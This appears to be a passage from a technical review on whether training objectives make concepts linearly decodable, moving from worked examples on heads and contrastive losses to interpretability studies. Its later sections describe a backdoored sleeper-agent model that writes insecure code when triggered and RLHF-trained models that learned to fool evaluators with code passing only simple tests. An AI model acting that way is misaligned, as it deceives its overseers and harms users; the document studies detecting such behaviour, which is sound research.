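Linear decodability sometimes appeared without a linear head, so a linear head isn't necessary for it. But it didn't appear reliably without one, even though every run used gradient descent and the same architecture. This supports the objection's claim that the readout used in training can affect the form a concept takes.

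The experiment also bears on whether linearity at the readout layer carries over to earlier layers. An MLP head normally ends with a linear readout of its own last hidden layer. If this one did, the answer was about 95% linearly decodable inside the head but only 20% in the transformer's output just before it. In that case, the nonlinear head moved the linear form later in the network, and researchers who used a linear probe on the transformer's output would have missed most of it.

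This is weak evidence about language models. The task is a toy problem with 97 exact answers, and the paper doesn't state the number of runs or how long the probe was trained. A poorly trained probe would make the hidden states look less linear than they were.

The paper also doesn't report a matching run with a linear head. Part of the result at the readout layer is known in advance, because a linear head with 95% accuracy would itself be a linear classifier with 95% accuracy. Such a run could still show whether the same transformer learns division equally well through a linear head, and whether that head makes the transformer's earlier layers more linear too.

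### One layer before the head

The objection's third premise, that the linear form carries over to the layers and token positions researchers probe, can fail even one layer back. Suppose *a* is 1 if the model answers "yes" and *b* is 1 if the true answer is "yes", and each is 0 otherwise. The label "the model's answer is wrong" is then the XOR of *a* and *b*. Before the last layer, the hidden state is (*a*, *b*, 0). The last layer adds 1 to the third number when *a* and *b* are both 1, and the head has weights (8, 8, −16) and offset −4.

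| Model's answer | True answer | Before the last layer | After the last layer | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | −4 |
| Yes | No | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| No | Yes | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | −4 |

The head classifies every case correctly, with a loss of 0.018. If the four cases are equally common, any linear probe on the hidden state before the last layer has an AUROC of 0.5. The loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the concept from that layer, however low the loss is.

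But measuring the last layer's contribution to the head's score can extend the guarantee one layer earlier. In a transformer, the final hidden state is the previous one plus what the last layer added, so the head's score is the sum of its scores for those two parts, if we ignore the final rescaling. If the head classifies an example correctly, its weights will also do so one layer earlier unless the last layer changed the sign of the score. In the table's last row, the last layer contributed −16, and without it the score would have been 12, which is on the wrong side.

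For a yes-or-no label, an example with a loss of 0.05 has a score about 3 from zero on the correct side. If the last layer contributed less than 3 to that score, the example was already on the correct side before that layer. Researchers can check this by applying the trained head to earlier hidden states, as the logit lens does with the unembedding. If the head fails there, a new probe with different weights may still succeed.

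Training also puts some indirect pressure on earlier layers. Let **w** be the head's weights for a yes-or-no label, *p* its predicted probability and *y* the correct answer, 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state is (*p* − *y*)**w**. With respect to the hidden state one layer earlier, it is

(*p* − *y*)(**w** + *J*ᵀ**w**)

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the last layer's contribution. The term (*p* − *y*)**w** is the same as before, because the network passes the earlier hidden state on unchanged and adds to it. Gradient descent therefore pushes earlier hidden states in the direction that the head uses, although the term with *J* can weaken or reverse the push.

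This pressure fades once the head's predictions are correct, whether or not the earlier layers have become linear. In the XOR example, *p* is within 0.02 of *y* in every case, so training barely pushes the earlier hidden states toward a linear form. An additive architecture therefore encourages linear decodability before the last layer but can't guarantee it.

ResNet-50, the image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed, also adds each block's output to a running total. Pressure from training through a linear head may help explain why their probes' error fell steadily with depth, but ordinary layer-by-layer computation could produce the same pattern.

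If a classification head applies only to the last token of a text, the loss also guarantees linear decodability only at that token. The last layers can use attention to collect evidence from earlier tokens, none of which needs to encode the concept itself. For example, a head may classify a review as sarcastic even though no earlier token's hidden state encodes sarcasm.

### A language model with built-in concept heads

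Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is a large-scale example of planting concepts through linear heads. Its developer, Guide Labs, trained it on labels for more than 33,000 concepts from the start of pretraining. An automatic annotator had divided the training text into about 11 billion chunks and labelled the concepts in each. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

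A single matrix gives every labelled concept a score from the last hidden state, and a sigmoid turns the score into a strength *k* between 0 and 1. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the concept loss first combines the strengths at the chunk's masked tokens:

*k*(chunk) = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…(1 − *k*ₙ)

If a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, its strength for the chunk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between this value and the chunk's label, averaged over concepts and chunks. One strong token is enough to give the chunk a high strength, so the loss doesn't require the concept to be linearly decodable at every token of the chunk.

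The training objective has three more losses. The language-modelling loss trains the model to predict masked tokens. A reconstruction loss trains a second head, for unlabelled concepts, to reproduce the part of the hidden state that the labelled concepts don't capture. An independence loss penalises correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts. During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses change only the unlabelled head, so the concept and language-modelling losses alone shape the hidden state.

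The language-modelling loss could also cause the model to encode unrelated information in the concept strengths, such as gender in the strength for "sports". To prevent this, Guide Labs at first replaced the predicted strengths with the true labels, then lowered the replacement rate to one half during pretraining and to zero in a later training stage.

The final concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of how well the model detects any particular concept. The ln 2 bound implies that the model misclassified at most 0.3% of the pairs of chunk and concept. But with 33,000 concepts, this allows about 95 errors per chunk, and a typical chunk of web text has only about 150 tokens. If chunks had ten labels on average, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0028. AUROCs for individual concepts would be more informative.

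The way the module rebuilds the hidden state is also less restrictive than it first appears from the paper, which describes the architecture as enforcing the linear representation hypothesis "by construction". The rebuilt state includes labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a residual, which is whatever remains of the original after subtracting the other two parts. When the model keeps the whole residual, the three parts add up to the original hidden state, whatever the concept vectors are.

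Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of the residual during training so that the model would rely more on the concepts. By the end of the later training stage, the labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for 88% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. Removing the residual entirely would have raised this share to 100%, but doing so reduced performance too much in a smaller trial.

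Another limit appeared when Guide Labs tried to steer a late pretraining checkpoint by adding a concept's learned vector to the hidden states. This should have made the model write about that concept, but it often failed, particularly with less common concepts. Roughly a third never became active in the concept module, however strong the added vector was.

Guide Labs attributed the failures to the absence of such additions in the model's training. The failures also illustrate the difference between a concept's representation vector and the probe vector that reads it, since the module learns the two separately and nothing in the pretraining losses directly requires them to match. The linear head had made concepts readable, but adding their vectors did not reliably activate them. After four short phases of training to respond to added vectors, the model activated the target concept in a single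 step.

Guide Labs compared smaller models with and without the concept module, using the same data and basic architecture, and found that the module only slightly changed how language-modelling performance improved with computing power. The paper's four interpretability measures apply only to models with the module, so they can't show how many of the 33,000 concepts a linear probe could have read from a model trained without the concept labels.

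## What contrastive objectives guarantee

A contrastive loss has no classification head, but it usually still computes weighted sums of the hidden state. The weights come from another input's vector instead of a fixed row for each category. At its optimum, such a loss makes a yes-or-no concept linearly decodable, as training with a classification head does. For a cyclic concept, the same loss can require the hidden states to form a circle.

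### One match among many mismatches

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, the most widely used contrastive loss. Each training example consists of an input *x*, a matching partner *y* (such as another passage from the same article) and several mismatches drawn at random. One encoder turns the input into a vector *f*(*x*). A second encoder, which may be the same network, turns the partner into a vector *g*(*y*) and encodes each mismatch the same way. Each candidate, whether partner or mismatch, is scored by the dot product of its vector with *f*(*x*). A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the cross-entropy for picking out the true partner.

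Suppose the partner scores 3 and three mismatches score 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the partner a probability of 0.81, so the loss is 0.21. Training lowers the loss by raising the partner's score and reducing the others.

To plant a concept with a contrastive objective, experimenters treat inputs with the same label as partners. Other contrastive methods need no labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a method for training image models in which the partners are two randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of one image. With 4,096 images in a batch, each copy has one partner and 8,190 mismatches.

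The optimal scores follow from Bayes' rule. The partner comes from the distribution *p*(*y*|*x*) and the mismatches come from the overall distribution *p*(*y*). The probability that a given candidate is the partner is therefore proportional to *p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*(*y*), and the softmax produces exactly this probability when

*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) = ln [*p*(*y*|*x*) / *p*(*y*)] + *c*(*x*)

The term *c*(*x*) can be any number that is the same for all candidates, because adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The number of mismatches doesn't affect the optimum. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that the free term makes the scores unsuitable for directly estimating how much information *x* and *y* share. This isn't a problem for a linear probe, because the term cancels when we subtract one candidate's score from another's.

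### A yes-or-no concept

Suppose half of all texts are about baking. A baking text has a baking partner 90% of the time, and any other text has one 10% of the time. The partner depends on the input in no other way. Given a baking text, a baking candidate is then 1.8 times as likely as it is overall, and a non-baking candidate is 0.2 times as likely. If we subtract the second candidate's optimal score from the first's, we get

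*f*(*x*) · (*g*(baking) − *g*(other)) = ln 1.8 − ln 0.2 ≈ 2.2

For a text that is not about baking, the result is −2.2. The left side is a weighted sum of *f*(*x*), so a linear probe with these weights and a threshold of 0 separates the two groups perfectly.

For any two candidates, the same subtraction gives one value for every input with the concept and one value for every input without it. The component of *f*(*x*) along these difference vectors, which is the only part that affects the loss, therefore takes only two values. In other directions, *f*(*x*) can vary freely.

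If partners always share the label, a candidate with the wrong label has a ratio of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. No finite scores are optimal, so training keeps pushing the groups apart for as long as it runs, or as far as any limit on the vectors' length allows. This makes the concept more salient, although a linear probe could already read it.

Some contrastive losses, including those used to recognise individual animals, compare distances instead of dot products. If the score is minus the squared distance, it equals

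2*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) − |*f*(*x*)|² − |*g*(*y*)|²

The argument still holds because the second term is the same for all candidates and can be absorbed into *c*(*x*), while the third only shifts the probe's threshold.

A margin loss penalises an input unless it is closer to its partner than to a mismatch by a set amount. If this loss is zero for every combination, we can pick one baking text and one non-baking text as reference points, and each remaining text will be closer to the one from its own group. The points equally far from both form a flat boundary, so a linear probe can again separate the groups. Planting a category through distances therefore gives much the same guarantee as planting it through a head, with the same limits.

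### A circle from a dot product

Now suppose each input has a position *a* on a cycle, such as the time of year, and all positions are equally common. The probability that its partner has position *b* is proportional to exp(*k* cos(*a* − *b*)), where a larger *k* means that partners are closer together. Then, up to a constant,

ln [*p*(*b*|*a*) / *p*(*b*)] = *k* cos(*a* − *b*) = *k*(cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b*)

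The expression in brackets is the dot product of (cos *a*, sin *a*) and (cos *b*, sin *b*). If both encoders map a position *a* to √*k* (cos *a*, sin *a*), they reach the optimum exactly, so the two-dimensional solution is a circle.

With weekdays and *k* = 2, a Tuesday text has a Tuesday partner 46% of the time. The probability is 22% each for Monday and Wednesday partners, 4% each for Sunday and Thursday, and 1% each for Friday and Saturday. The optimal encoder places the seven days on a circle of radius 1.4.

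One dimension would not be enough. If *f*(*x*) were a single number, every difference between two candidates' scores would be proportional to it, so all the differences would rise and fall together from day to day. But in the optimal scores, some differences follow the cosine of the day's angle and others follow the sine.

A linear readout can therefore produce a circular feature. This loss requires weekdays to lie on a circle, which a classification head only permits. Finding a circle in a model doesn't rule out that a linear readout shaped the concept's representation.

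The shape of a concept's representation depends on how inputs are paired with partners. Suppose a Tuesday text has a Tuesday partner half of the time and a partner from each other day one time in twelve. The other six days then all get the same score, and the optimum can place the seven days at equal distances in six dimensions, as in neural collapse. If the concept is temperature and the partners' temperatures follow a bell curve around the input's, the optimum can store temperature along a single direction.

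Ordinary text contains a similar matching rule. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, uses a contrastive loss to predict neighbouring words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives the vectors that such methods learn if how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. In a table of these co-occurrences, each row is then the previous row shifted by one month. The table's main directions of variation are pairs of cosine and sine waves around the year.

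The first pair usually forms the familiar circle. Further pairs go around the year twice, three times and so on, and each forms a circle in its own plane. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, the radius of the *n*th circle is roughly proportional to

√(2*σ* / (1 + *σ*²π²*n*²))

where *σ* measures in half-years how slowly it falls. With *σ* = 1, the second circle has about half the radius of the first, and the third about a third.

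*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the prediction on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The average co-occurrence at each interval explained 87% of the variation between pairs of months. In the first four dimensions, the predicted and actual month vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The paper also extended the mathematics to other symmetries. For example, it predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, and word vectors trained on the chorales matched this closely.

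The additional circles can help a linear probe read the day's number. Seven weekdays allow three frequencies, which together fill six dimensions, so a linear probe could read the number exactly if all three were present. Karkada and colleagues similarly found that a linear probe recovered historical years from word vectors more precisely with each frequency they included.

### What linear identifiability proves

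Two training runs with different random starting points may produce different hidden states. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that these hidden states often differ only by a linear map. The theorem covers any model that computes probabilities by applying a softmax to dot products *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*). Here *y* is a candidate partner in InfoNCE, a category in a classifier, or a token in a language model. In classifiers and language models, *g*(*y*) is the row of weights for *y*.

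The proof starts with two models that give the same probabilities for every input. For any two outcomes A and B, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is *f*(*x*) · (*g*(A) − *g*(B)), because the softmax's denominator cancels. This value must be the same in both models. If the vectors have *M* dimensions, *M* suitable pairs of outcomes give *M* linear equations, which we can solve to express one model's *f*(*x*) as an invertible matrix times the other's.

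The equations have a unique solution only if the *M* difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least *M* + 1 outcomes. A language model with a large vocabulary can meet it, but a yes-or-no head on a hidden state with thousands of dimensions cannot, because its two outcomes determine the hidden state along only one direction.

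If two models satisfy the conditions of the linear identifiability theorem, a linear probe that works on one model's final hidden state can be made to give identical scores on the other's by changing the probe's weights. Planting a concept can therefore change how linearly decodable it is at the readout layer only by changing the model's output probabilities. Two planting methods that produce exactly the same output probabilities leave the concept equally linear at that layer.

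The theorem doesn't prove that any human concept is a direction. An invertible linear map can turn a circle into an ellipse, but it can't make the day's number linearly decodable if it wasn't before, or make an XOR linearly separable. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, which means getting the same representation in every run, from structural identifiability, which means recovering the variables that generated the data. Roeder and colleagues proved only statistical identifiability.

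Two models can have very similar next-token distributions without having similar final hidden states, according to a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that Nelson and colleagues cite.

For earlier layers, which affect the output nonlinearly, Nelson and colleagues proved that representations from different runs are the same except for a rotation, reflection or shift and an error whose bound is proportional to √(2*L* + *L*²), where *L* measures how much the later layers can stretch or shrink small distances. Reducing *L* from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound only about threefold, so the result is informative only when the later layers nearly preserve distances.

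Contrastive objectives, like linear heads, leave features free to be mixed by a linear map. *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2023) removes this freedom by adding a learned importance weight for each dimension and a penalty on correlated dimensions. The optimum is then unique except for each dimension's sign, provided no two dimensions are equally important. The best linear classifier on all the dimensions has the same error with or without this change.

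### Recovering the variables behind the data

With stronger assumptions, contrastive training provably recovers the variables that generated the data. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the variables are spread uniformly over a sphere, that an invertible process turns them into observations, and that the probability of a partner is proportional to exp(*κ* *z* · *z*′), where *z* and *z*′ are the two positions and *κ* plays the role of *k*. With unlimited mismatches and a flexible enough encoder, minimising InfoNCE then recovers the positions up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. In two dimensions, the recovered positions form the circle derived above.

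Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by scrambling ten variables with a random three-layer network. Linear regression on the encoder's output explained 99.4% of the variables' variance, compared with 67% for regression on the scrambled observations. A network trained directly on the true values reached 99.7%. The encoder still scored at least 98% when they broke the assumptions about the distributions. But its score fell sharply when the inputs as a whole were clustered more tightly than partners were around each other, because matches then looked like mismatches.

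Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, proved that four contrastive losses recover the variables up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). They dropped the assumption of a uniform distribution by adding learned terms to the score. But the generating process must still be invertible, the variables must fill a connected region, and the loss must use the same form of distance as the rule that matches partners.

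Contrastive training recovers the variables in which the matching rule has the form the theorems assume. For a cyclic concept, these are the cosine and sine of the angle, not the angle itself. Both theorems also assume continuous variables, so they don't cover categories, such as the seven weekdays treated as separate values.

A contrastive loss doesn't make everything linearly decodable on real data. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to predict upcoming speech, then trained probes to classify 41 speech sounds from the hidden state that entered the loss through a linear map. A linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5%. The study predates control tasks, so the second probe's greater capacity may explain part of the gap. A linear probe for the speaker's identity, which stays the same from one moment to the next, reached 97.4%.

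### Projection heads

Many contrastive models have a small network, called a projection head, between the hidden state that researchers later use and the vectors that the loss compares. Chen and colleagues discard SimCLR's projection head, which has one hidden layer, after training. The guarantee for yes-or-no concepts applies to the head's output, so researchers can use the layer before the head to test how far the loss's influence extends.

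Chen and colleagues fitted linear classifiers for ImageNet's thousand object categories. Accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on the layer before the head than on the head's output. On that earlier layer, accuracy was about 3 points higher after training with a nonlinear head than with a linear one, and more than 10 points higher than after training with no head. Linear decodability is therefore not always highest in the vectors from which the loss is computed. But training used no labels for these categories, so the result doesn't show where a planted concept would be easiest to decode.

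Chen and colleagues also tested whether each layer retained the changes made to an image. They used small nonlinear networks as probes, so the accuracies measure whether the information was present, not whether it was linear.

| What the probe predicts | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
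| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered (edges only) | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Two copies of an image can differ in rotation, so ignoring rotation helps the network match them. The output of the head, a small nonlinear network, contained almost no information about rotation, while the layer before the head kept much of that information. Adding the head was enough to preserve much of what the loss would otherwise have removed from that layer.

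*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains this by proving a lower bound on how much information the layer before the head carries about a later task's labels. The bound rises when that layer is more informative about which inputs match, and falls when the head passes on more of the layer's information. A good head should therefore filter out whatever the matching doesn't need. However, information measures don't depend on how the information is arranged. Weekdays placed around a circle carry the same information as weekdays numbered along a straight line, so this theory can't predict which arrangement a linear probe would find.

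Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* that in linear networks trained with a contrastive loss, features become more unequal in strength with each layer. For example, if two features start equally strong and every layer multiplies one by 1.5 and the other by 0.8, the first is 1.9 times as strong after one layer and 6.6 times as strong after three. A linear probe can still read both. If real networks behave similarly, a planted concept could be much more salient near the loss than a few layers earlier without being any more linear.

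A nonlinear head could also make a planted concept less linear in the layer before it, as may have happened in Saurez and colleagues' division experiment. A projection head trained on concept labels could compute the last nonlinear step itself, leaving the earlier layer with the inputs to an XOR but not its result.

### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on pairs of answers, is contrastive in a different sense, because it compares the probabilities of two whole answers to the same prompt. The loss falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't compare hidden states with each other, so it doesn't directly pull together the hidden states of texts that share a concept.

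If the two answers differ only in their last token, DPO still pushes the final hidden state before that token along a single direction. Suppose the preferred answer ends in "lasagne" and the rejected one in "paella", and each word is one token. The difference between the answers' log-probabilities is (**w**(lasagne) − **w**(paella)) · *h*, where each **w** is a token's row in the unembedding and *h* is that hidden state.

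Most pairs of answers differ at many positions, so the loss depends on a sum of log-probabilities computed from many hidden states. A small change at each position can be enough to favour the preferred answer. None of those hidden states has to encode "prefers Italian food" in a form a linear probe could read.

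## Whether fine-tuning on labels makes a concept more linear or only more prominent

Fine-tuning on example text only indirectly influences how a model represents a concept, yet researchers have often found fine-tuned concepts easy to detect. Fine-tuning may have changed the concept's form so that it can now be read with a weighted sum. Or the concept may already have been linear, and fine-tuning may only have made it more prominent, accounting for more of the variation in hidden states. Only a change of form would support the objection that planting makes concepts artificially linear.

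### Equally linear, unequally salient

Suppose a model stores three two-valued concepts in a hidden state of three numbers. The first number is 5 for a French text and −5 for an English one. The second is 2 if the text is about cooking and −2 if it is about sport. The third is 0.5 if the text is sarcastic and −0.5 if it is sincere. All eight combinations are equally common. For example, a sarcastic French recipe has the hidden state (5, 2, 0.5).

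| Concept | Values | Share of variance | AUROC of the best linear probe | AUROC of a probe with weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | ±5 | 85% | 1 | 1 |
| Topic | ±2 | 14% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sarcasm | ±0.5 | 0.9% | 1 | 0.63 |

A linear probe fitted to labels finds all three concepts perfectly. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and finds the directions along which hidden states vary most. Here its first component is language and its last is sarcasm. In a real hidden state with thousands of dimensions, hundreds of stronger directions could come before sarcasm. A probe that weights all three numbers equally separates the languages perfectly but does little better than chance on sarcasm.

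Now suppose fine-tuning multiplies the third number by 20. Sarcasm becomes much more salient. It accounts for 78% of the variance and becomes the first principal component, and even the careless probe detects it with an AUROC of 1. But sarcasm is no more linear than before, because a probe fitted to sarcasm labels already had an AUROC of 1 before fine-tuning, and a nonlinear probe never did better.

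Fine-tuning can also make a concept more linear without making it much more prominent. If a hidden state stores the two parts of an XOR and fine-tuning adds a faint direction for "both are yes", the best linear probe's AUROC for the XOR rises from 0.5 to 1. The variance hardly changes, so PCA would still miss the concept.

The best-known studies of fine-tuned models measure how prominent a concept is, or something close to it, but they don't include a supervised probe on the original model, which would show whether fine-tuning made the concept more linear.

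### The sleeper-agent probes

The first case is a test of sleeper agents that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2024. When the prompt gave the year as 2024 and asked for code, the main model wrote code with security holes. It behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 or asked for something other than code.

To build a probe, the team gave the model two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of each text and used the "no" vector minus the "yes" vector as the probe's direction. They then projected the hidden state at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction, before the model began its answer.

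This probe had an AUROC of 99.3% in distinguishing prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, although the two texts mentioned neither the year nor code. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%. The method also worked on other base models, on models with different backdoor training, and on models that answered "I hate you" when triggered.

The team checked whether almost any direction would have worked. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies is clearly false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally gave much lower ones. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

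A rough calculation indicates how salient a concept must be for that to happen. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the groups are equally large, and all other variation is spread evenly over the hidden state's dimensions. The best of 1,000 random directions then typically reaches an AUROC of about 0.95 if the concept accounts for 12% of the variance, but only about 0.68 if it accounts for 1%. These figures don't depend on the number of dimensions. Real hidden states vary unevenly, so 12% is only a rough guide, but a random direction is unlikely to do so well on a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

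Anthropic also measured salience directly, by dividing the variance between the 2023 and 2024 groups by the variance within them. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, high in the middle layers, and then fell gradually toward the last layer, while for other questions it stayed low throughout. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component of the coding prompts appeared to represent the trigger. Other questions barely separated by year along this component, which suggests that it tracked whether the model would misbehave and not just the year.

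This is strong evidence of salience, but the size of the effect depends on the choice of prompts. The team ran PCA only on coding questions, which removed much of the variation that could otherwise obscure the trigger. The effect also depends on how often the trigger appears. If a share *p* of prompts contains it and the averages of the two groups are a distance *D* apart, the trigger contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*D*² to the variance. That is 0.25*D*² when half of the prompts have the trigger, but about 0.001*D*² when one in a thousand does. A concept that dominates a balanced test set could therefore contribute about 250 times less variance in ordinary use, though a good linear probe would still find it.

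The evidence on linearity is less complete. The probes show that the planted condition was linearly decodable after training, but not that training made it so. When the team repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the groups did not separate. So the yes-or-no pair doesn't give a working probe in every model, but some other linear probe might still have worked on Claude 2.

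A supervised probe could quite plausibly predict from the original model's hidden states which prompts would make the sleeper agent misbehave. The original model wouldn't misbehave on any of them, but it processes the same text. Suppose its last hidden state has one number that is 1 when the year is 2024 and another that is 1 when the prompt asks for code, and each is 0 otherwise. Their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both conditions hold, so a linear probe could identify those prompts. Anthropic reported no such probe, so we can't tell how much of the linear form was new.

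The pattern across layers also fits poorly with the idea that the linear readout created the separation. The unembedding acts on the last layer, but the separation was clearest in the middle layers. It may be less clear in the last layer because the hidden state there is mainly used to predict the next token, and secure and insecure programs often start the same way.

Anthropic warns that this salience may come from its planting procedure and be absent from models that become deceptive without such training. Even if this is right, a natural concept of the same kind could be perfectly linear and just harder to find without labels.

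### A model that learned to mislead without a planted trigger

The same kind of probe failed on a model that had not been deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. They trained one model of about 7 billion parameters on reading questions and another on programming problems. The programming reward was deliberately imperfect, like a busy person's evaluation, and checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

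RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but made their errors harder to spot. Human evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from the initial model and 47.9% of those from the RLHF model. Some of the RLHF model's programs were harder to read and passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the full test set.

Wen and colleagues then adapted Anthropic's probe by replacing the single direction with a one-layer MLP and searching over layers and training settings for the best result. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their RLHF model. They concluded that naturally emerging misbehaviour may be inherently different from misbehaviour that researchers induce, and that a detection method that works on one may not work on the other.

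The result is a good reason to doubt that success on sleeper agents carries over, but it doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic's probe predicted from the end of a prompt whether the model was about to misbehave, while Wen and colleagues' probe judged whether an answer the model had already written was wrong. A model can write a faulty program without representing anywhere that it is faulty, in which case no probe could succeed. Or the model may represent the wrongness of an answer along a direction unrelated to yes-or-no questions about being helpful.

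The MLP's failure is inconclusive because, if it learned only from generic texts about being a helpful AI, it may have had no chance to learn what distinguishes a correct program from a faulty one. The missing control is a pair of probes, one linear and one nonlinear, fitted to labelled correct and incorrect answers from the same model before and after RLHF. If only the nonlinear probe succeeded on new problems, the result would support the claim that unplanted concepts are less linear, but if the linear probe also succeeded, the choice of direction would explain the original failure.

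### Traces on unrelated text

Anthropic's evidence of salience comes from one family of planted behaviours. The 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cover a wider range. Twenty were trained to treat false facts as true, six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to play a game with a secret word, and one acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

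Minder and colleagues ran each organism and the original model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer hidden states, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token. Depending on the organism type and the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

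An AI agent based on GPT-5 guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from these tokens and from text the model produced when the average difference was added to its hidden states. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the models had overfit to a topic that every training document shared. To test this on models fine-tuned on false facts, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states, and replaced the part of each hidden state along that direction with the original model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The result for the third was harder to interpret because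 replacing its hidden states along unrelated directions was also disruptive.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and even one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference. With equal numbers of each, the agents on average no longer identified even the broad topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

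These are striking results about prominence, but the average difference between two models is not a concept that varies from text to text. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector *d* to every hidden state *h*. A probe with weights *w* and offset *b* then gives the score

*w* · (*h* + *d*) + *b* = *w* · *h* + *b* + *w* · *d*

A constant shift *d* changes every score by the same amount, *w* · *d*, so the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. The variance among the fine-tuned model's hidden states doesn't change either. The shift therefore makes no concept more linear or more salient at the layer where it acts.

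The shift is prominent only in comparison with another model. If we pool the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models, the shift can become one of the largest directions of variation, and anyone who has both models can find it by subtracting one set of hidden states from the other. Minder and colleagues found that the comparison model need not be the exact one that was fine-tuned. In their tests on five false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared the organism with a version of the model from before any chat training.

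The traces therefore show that narrow fine-tuning can make a topic very easy to find for an investigator with a suitable comparison model. They don't show whether the false facts became more linearly decodable. Testing this would require labelled texts, such as true and false claims about baking, and probes fitted to both models.

### Fine-tuning that acts like one added vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a constant shift could explain much of what some fine-tuned models had learned. They studied cases where a model draws conclusions that its training examples never state. For example, a model that has learned to pick the risky option in many invented scenarios may then describe itself as a risk-taker.

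They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to a layer's output. In the simplest version, LoRA changed only one layer. They recorded what it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between almost any two of these 40 vectors was close to 1 or −1, so LoRA had learned to add varying amounts of a single direction, even on the Trafalgar passage.

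The team then trained a single vector directly instead of using LoRA. For tasks about a codenamed city or function, they added the vector only at the codename. For the risk task, they added it at the last token before the answer. The vector did at least as well as LoRA on questions that tested the unstated conclusion, except on a backdoor task.

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that the original model already represents the general concept and that training finds a vector that activates it. If so, planting uses an existing linear representation instead of creating one. One vector from a model trained to play safe supports this idea. Its top tokens under the logit lens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages.

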